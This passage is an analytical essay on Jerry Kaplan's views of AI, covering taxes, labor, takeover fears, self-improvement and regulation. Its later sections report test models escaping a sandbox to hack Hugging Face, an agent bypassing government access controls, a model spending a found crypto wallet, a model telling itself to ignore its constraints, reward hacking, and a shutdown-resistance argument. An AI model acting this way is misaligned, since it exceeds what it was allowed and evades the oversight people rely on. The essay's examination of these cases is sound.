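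The index would have to measure more than the number of shareholders. Otherwise, a founder could keep 99% of a company and give one share each to a million people. It would also need a rule for pension funds, which each count as one shareholder but hold shares for many people.

A more serious objection is that Kaplan's index would have the least influence on the companies he was most concerned about until they became profitable. A lower tax rate on profits saves little for a company that has hardly any, and Fortune (2026) notes that the soaring share prices of AI companies do not yet reflect taxable profits. The article also argues against special taxes on computing power or AI output, because they penalize companies for adopting new technology, and favors broad taxes on income or consumption. Kaplan's index largely avoids that criticism because it applies to every company.

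A rival proposal, published by the LPE Project, a forum on law and political economy, avoids this difficulty by taxing AI companies in newly issued shares, which would go into a public trust. A plan by Senator Bernie Sanders would use this method to take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, worth an estimated $7 trillion. The public would gain ownership whether or not the companies responded to incentives. But the trust would concentrate control in one public body, whereas Kaplan wanted individuals to hold the shares and choose among companies.

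### From the 2016 book to generative AI

*Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016) is a general introduction to the field. In an interview about the book, Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Kaplan described AI as a "grab bag" of techniques without a good definition. He said John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, thought intelligence was the ability to reason and tried to put mathematical logic into programs, while Frank Rosenblatt tried to imitate how brain cells interact, which led to neural networks. Kaplan attributed the later success of neural networks mainly to computers a million times more powerful and to the mass of data now in electronic form, and much less to scientific advances.

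Kaplan thought it was a mistake to call machines creative. He said that a program trained on enough Renaissance paintings can classify new ones by style and, when run in reverse, produce pictures that look like them. This description roughly anticipated image generators. He considered the process purely mathematical and expected people to stop seeing it as creative once they were used to it.

Kaplan argued that machines do not have to be ethical as long as they behave acceptably. He was less interested in moral theory than in questions of ordinary manners, such as whether a self-driving car may take a parking space that a person is waiting for, or whether a robot may stand in line for its owner. He noted that ticket scalpers' programs already jumped the line, and that people would have demanded laws against this if they could have seen it happening. He also warned about machines that exploit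 sympathy, such as a cute robot that would collect dollars all day by begging, even though it is really a vending machine.

The publicity for the book was less consistent about what machines are. The Commonwealth Club's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a summary of an event with Kaplan, refers to a future in which "machines pursue goals independent of their creators". Two months earlier, he had told the Carnegie Council that a dangerous machine would result from a design mistake and would not be acting on its own. He has since developed the second view, including in his 2026 essay and interview.

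*Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* followed in 2024. It introduces systems that produce text, images and other content on request, which the public had barely encountered when he wrote the earlier book. According to the description of his Stanford course from the same period, students discuss whether machines can create or be conscious, a question he had dismissed in 2016. This change in emphasis does not show that he changed his mind, but he evidently no longer thought he could dismiss the question in a sentence.

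His treatment of law broadened as well. In 2015 and 2016 he was mostly concerned with who is responsible when an autonomous machine does harm. He expected ordinary product liability law to answer this for self-driving cars, and even advised drivers in danger to switch on the autopilot and let go of the wheel. This was bad advice, because the systems then on sale required the driver to stay in charge. The recent course also covers AI within the legal system, its misuse by governments, and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings). On work, he still asks whether the benefits will be widely shared or go to "a lucky few".

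### The forecasts and the labor market

In January 2016 Kaplan expected the upheaval in work within "the next couple of decades", and about half of that time has passed. Late in 2016 he made a more specific forecast, that radiology would soon be obsolete, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

Broad labor figures for the United States show little sign of upheaval. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported an analysis by Peter McCrory, chief economist at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. If AI were replacing workers, unemployment should have risen faster in occupations where people use Claude to automate many of the tasks than in those where they use it to automate few, but McCrory found no such difference. He also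 found no occupation in which Claude handled every task.

McCrory works for a company with an interest in the answer, but his conclusion contradicts its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A more important limitation is that a comparison between occupations can miss graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last one.

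Payroll records do not have this gap, since they show whom employers have on staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison allowed for shocks that affected a whole company, but the study is observational, and technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom.

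These findings are compatible, because workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the labor force and can do badly while total employment barely moves. Together the findings support Kaplan's view that AI would not abolish work in general, but they fit poorly with his explanation of who would suffer. If outdated skills were the problem, experienced workers should be in the most trouble, but so far beginners seem to be. A loan for retraining would do little for people who have recent training and cannot get a first job.

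The pace of change is also in doubt. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees with Kaplan that AI belongs in the history of technologies such as electricity, and compares its scale to that of the industrial revolution. But he stresses that it takes time to turn an invention into products and for people to change how they work. He expects jobs to become radically different, but doesn't expect any single laboratory breakthrough to suddenly put everyone out of work. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and he makes an exception for a break with past patterns, for instance through recursive self-improvement. If he is right about the delay, workers will have more time to adapt than Kaplan feared.

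Kaplan's forecast about capital has held up better. If a half share of the largest AI companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total, and the increase in value has gone to their shareholders. But these prices depend on profits that investors expect, most of which the companies have not yet earned. The prices also do not show that shareholders have gained at the expense of wages.

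## His case against fears of an AI takeover

Kaplan's books were mostly about who gains and who loses when AI does what its owners want. In July 2026 he addressed a different fear, an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and displace or destroy humanity. His essay for the online magazine Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, responded to an article the magazine had published in June. He returned to the subject in October, when Lehmann (2026) interviewed him for Quillette in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

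### Miotti's case for a ban

The June article, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), was by Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to keep advanced AI under human control. He described superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security forces. He pointed out that the leading AI companies openly aim to build it.

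Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data rather than writing it line by line. They can test what it does but cannot fully explain how it works. Miotti cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Because AI's abilities are growing much faster than research on controlling it, Miotti expected a superintelligent system to pursue its own objectives with nobody able to stop it. Even if one company solved the control problem, a less careful rival could still go ahead.

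Miotti thought governments could enforce a ban because so few companies supply the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. The data centers use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. Countries that joined the treaty would forbid the work at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone else who attempted it. He wanted them to act soon, because better algorithms and chips might within a few years make such projects small enough to hide.

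Miotti's argument is least developed where it moves from a system that nobody understands to a system with objectives of its own. He mostly asserts this step, and relies on warnings from prominent scientists and executives. Kaplan attacks it, but he also answers claims that Miotti did not make. He disputes a scenario in which machines reprogram themselves, adopt new goals and decide that humanity is a nuisance. Miotti does not describe this scenario, and he mentions self-improvement only when he complains that companies are removing people from AI development. Kaplan is really arguing against a wider school of thought, whose members he calls "doomers".

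### Intelligence as a single quantity

Kaplan argues that it makes no sense to say machines will exceed human intelligence, because there is no scale on which to compare them. He considers intelligence a subjective judgment, like beauty or virtue, and cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, such as linguistic, spatial and musical. Kaplan presents Gardner's theory as settled, but many psychologists reject it because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He also distrusts benchmarks, the standard tests used to rank AI models. A program that passes the bar exam has mostly shown that it can recall the law, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions.

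A reader commenting on the essay asked what this had to do with the danger, and whether Kaplan denied that AI was getting better at a wide range of work, including programming and mathematics. The objection is a good one, because an AI that could break into computers, manipulate people and do scientific research would be dangerous even if no one could rank it against a human on a single scale.

Kaplan's doubts about benchmarks are the closest the essay comes to an answer, but they do not apply to results from real work, some of which he reports himself. Researchers across Stanford, in fields from physics to history, told him that AI was revolutionizing their work.

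Kaplan tries to explain away the hacking success of Anthropic's Mythos model. Miotti had quoted the head of the US National Security Agency, who said that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Kaplan suspects that the 10,000 severe software flaws Mythos reportedly found were a much smaller number of bugs that showed up in several ways. He attributes its success to fast, systematic search, which also explains why computers win at chess. He may be right about the numbers, but whether a model breaks in through intelligence or exhaustive search makes little difference to the system's owner.

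### How far self-improvement can go

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself and each improvement helps it make the next. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", as quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

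Kaplan answers that programs have been writing programs for decades. The first programmers wrote simple machine commands, and some dismissed Fortran, an early language closer to human notation, as "not real programming". Each later language hid more of the machine's workings, until one line could stand for thousands of operations. The programmer's job was always to turn a description of what was wanted into a language the computer could use. Someone who types a request into a chatbot does the same job in English, so Kaplan sees a computer that programs itself as the natural end of this history.

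The comparison leaves out what worries people like Good. An AI agent that runs experiments on training methods may discover something that makes its successor more capable, whereas a program that translates Fortran into machine commands does not discover how to build a better translator.

Kaplan's second argument does not depend on the history. He grants that AI systems could improve themselves step by step without human help, but says that nearly every real process reaches a point where no further improvement is possible. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to load a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but could never make the page arrive before the user asks for it.

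This shows that there is a limit, but not where it lies. A simple model makes the difference clear. If the first round of improvement brings a gain g, and every later round brings a fixed fraction r of the gain before it, the total is

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r), for r between 0 and 1.

Every such process levels off, but the total is twice the first gain if r is 0.5 and a hundred times the first gain if r is 0.99. The browser is an unusually favorable example for Kaplan because its limit is known and close. At a tenth of a second, the programmer has already saved 99% of the time anyone could save, whereas nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI research.

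Evidence from late 2026 shows agents doing a growing share of that research, though people still direct it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, according to Fortune (2026).

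OpenAI published success rates in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures for tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

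The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The August paper *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported that even the best agents still struggled with open-ended research. The researchers called this finding tentative and acknowledged that they were already known for taking a side in the debate about self-improvement.

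Kaplan is therefore right that no runaway process was under way in 2026. OpenAI's staff still chose the research priorities and judged the results, and the company expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress below what its usage figures might suggest. Cost may be one bottleneck, since Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers ran up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

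But success rates that double in seven months are not leveling off either. A plateau might also be hard to recognize. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, found that abilities relevant to AI research and development were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

### Goals, bugs and the escape from a test

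Kaplan relies most on his third argument, that computers have no goals except those people give them. He sees no reason to think that a superintelligent AI would do anything but "sit there waiting for some input from us". If a system does something its user didn't intend, he calls that a bug. If someone orders an AI to wipe out humanity and it has the means, he would blame that person. He had already taken this position in his 2016 Carnegie Council interview.

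Kaplan's main example was a recent OpenAI test of two models' hacking skills, run in an environment cut off from the internet. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported that the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they had identified it as a possible source of material for completing the test. Kaplan stressed that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the program to pursue advanced attacks. Once free, he wrote, it "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results" rather than setting goals of its own.

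In its later technical report on the incident, OpenAI agrees with much of this. It had disabled certain safeguards to see what the models could really do, and it describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. But it also says that the actions were unintended and the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents had also begun to communicate with one another unexpectedly, and they attacked OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The instruction to attack explains why the models were hacking, but not why they hacked a real company.

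Kaplan's critics argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe while pursuing exactly the goal it was given, and that it hardly matters whether the AI "wants" anything. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a will to live, the robot could have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

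Calling such behavior a bug does not answer the objection, because a bug may crash a browser but does not make it look for a way past security controls. Programmers can also usually trace an ordinary bug to particular lines of code and rewrite them, which they cannot do with a trained model. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known believers in the takeover scenario, discusses with Mounk why AI is harder to control than traditional software.

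The Hugging Face break-in was also one of several such cases. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more reports of worrying behavior and promised to publish such cases regularly. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. By mid-October the total had reached 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It questioned whether it had permission to use the money, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and used them to complete a task.

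These cases mostly support Kaplan's description of the machines. The agents that took the hospital data and spent the cryptocurrency were trying to finish assigned work, and neither had taken up an unrelated project. The model that told itself to ignore its constraints fits his description less well, but nothing shows that it had acquired a new goal.

They do not support his conclusion that there is little to fear. Nobody asked for these actions, so human misuse does not explain them, and OpenAI took months to discover many of them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, suggests that they result from training, in which an automated program scores the model's work. If the model cheats and the program misses it, the model is rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. If Bengio is right, developers can unintentionally train models to cheat, which makes Kaplan's assurance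 that machines only have the goals people give them much less comforting.

Kaplan also claims that AI has made computers more transparent than ever, because a user can click on the "thinking" indicator and read a chatbot's reasoning. The wallet case partly supports this, since OpenAI could reconstruct from the model's written reasoning how it came to justify the payment. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that this kind of oversight is weakening as models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

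The reports did not change Kaplan's mind about a takeover. In the October interview he called the idea that AI systems will rise up against humanity "complete and absolute nonsense", and the public debate a "clown show". But he told Lehmann that agents are different from chatbots, which he compared to a dog that can bark but can't bite.

A chatbot produces words that someone has to act on before anything happens, whereas an agent can run programs, spend money and log in to other computers. An agent may also take many actions after a single instruction, so it does not fit the picture of a machine that sits waiting for input. Chatbots can also do harm, since Kaplan accepts that people could use AI to design a deadly virus, and words may be enough for that.

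### Regulating uses instead of capabilities

Kaplan wants clear government standards that promote good uses of AI and suppress harmful ones, administered at low cost to AI companies. The risks he takes seriously include cybersecurity and product liability, but he opposes banning AI above some level of ability.

He first argues that nobody could define what was banned, because no test separates a superintelligent system from today's systems, or research that leads to superintelligence from other advanced research. A government that took the ban seriously would therefore have to stop all advanced AI research and withdraw the leading products from sale. His point about intelligence supports this argument. Miotti's definition describes a finished system that could overpower a state, but a regulator would need a test that applies before anyone has built one. A treaty could use a substitute, such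 as a cap on the computing power used in training, but Miotti's article does not propose one.

Kaplan's objection to enforcement is weaker. He says that a large data center might be mining bitcoin, streaming films or processing Amazon orders, and that treating every one as a superintelligence project is like assuming that all speedboats off South America carry drugs. This is a fair point about satellite photographs, but Miotti also relied on the handful of companies that make advanced chips, and Kaplan does not discuss them. Sales records could show which buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips, which services like Zoom don't need for calls. Inspectors would still have to go inside to find out whether the owner was training a new model or running an existing one.

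Kaplan also argues that a ban would block AI's benefits. The same AI that could design a virus could help design a vaccine, and he thinks advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and he estimates that self-driving vehicles could cut their economic and social toll by 80–90%. But self-driving cars do not require superintelligence, and Miotti did not propose to ban them. The benefits count against the treaty only if Kaplan is right that a ban could not be limited to superintelligence.

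Kaplan's own alternative, rules about uses, might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened inside a developer's test before any customer had used the more advanced of the two models. He partly addresses this early in the essay, when he calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve at least the more powerful" systems. That is sensible, but a regulator would then have to draw a line by capability after all, to decide which systems need approval. The line would matter less than under a ban, because systems above it would be tested rather than prohibited.

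Another reader of the essay agreed with Kaplan that AI has no will of its own, but worried about governments. Armies, police forces and intelligence agencies can use AI for surveillance and targeting while engineers, officials and operators each deny responsibility. Such uses are harder to regulate because governments would be regulating themselves.

### Robot weapons in 2015

In July 2015 more than a thousand scientists and technology figures, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Kaplan (2015) opposed the ban in *Robot Weapons*, an opinion piece for the New York Times.

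He compared such weapons with the land mine, which explodes under anyone who steps on it. A mine with a cheap camera, he argued, could tell a child from an adult or check for a uniform. A machine would not shoot out of fear or hatred. Soldiers might also die while waiting for a person to approve an action that a computer could start at once. He wanted countries to treat the matter as an engineering problem, with international standards, mandatory testing and controls on weapons in service.

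The ethicist Wendell Wallach replied within two weeks in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015). He pointed out that most land mines are buried, where dirt would cover the camera, and that 161 countries had already signed a treaty against anti-personnel mines. His broader objection was that Kaplan had only shown that a robot might do better than a soldier in particular situations. He argued that a leader who expects to lose no troops may be more willing to start a war, and that one war that a machine started by accident would cancel out all the lives saved. Kaplan's piece does not address these risks. Wallach conceded that a ban would be hard to agree on and that no inspection system would be foolproof.

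Kaplan's view of regulation has hardly changed since then. In both debates he pointed to the lives that the technology could save, and he preferred standards and testing to a ban, which he thought would fail. In 2015 his reason was that autonomous weapons were too cheap and easy to build for a ban to work. Frontier AI takes enormous data centers and scarce chips, so in 2026 he could not use that argument, and he argued instead that it is hard to tell what a data center is for.

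In 2015 he also wrote that an autonomous weapon "has to be fully controllable", and that someone would have to demonstrate that it was. He did not repeat this condition in his later reply to Miotti, and the agents in OpenAI's reports would not meet it.
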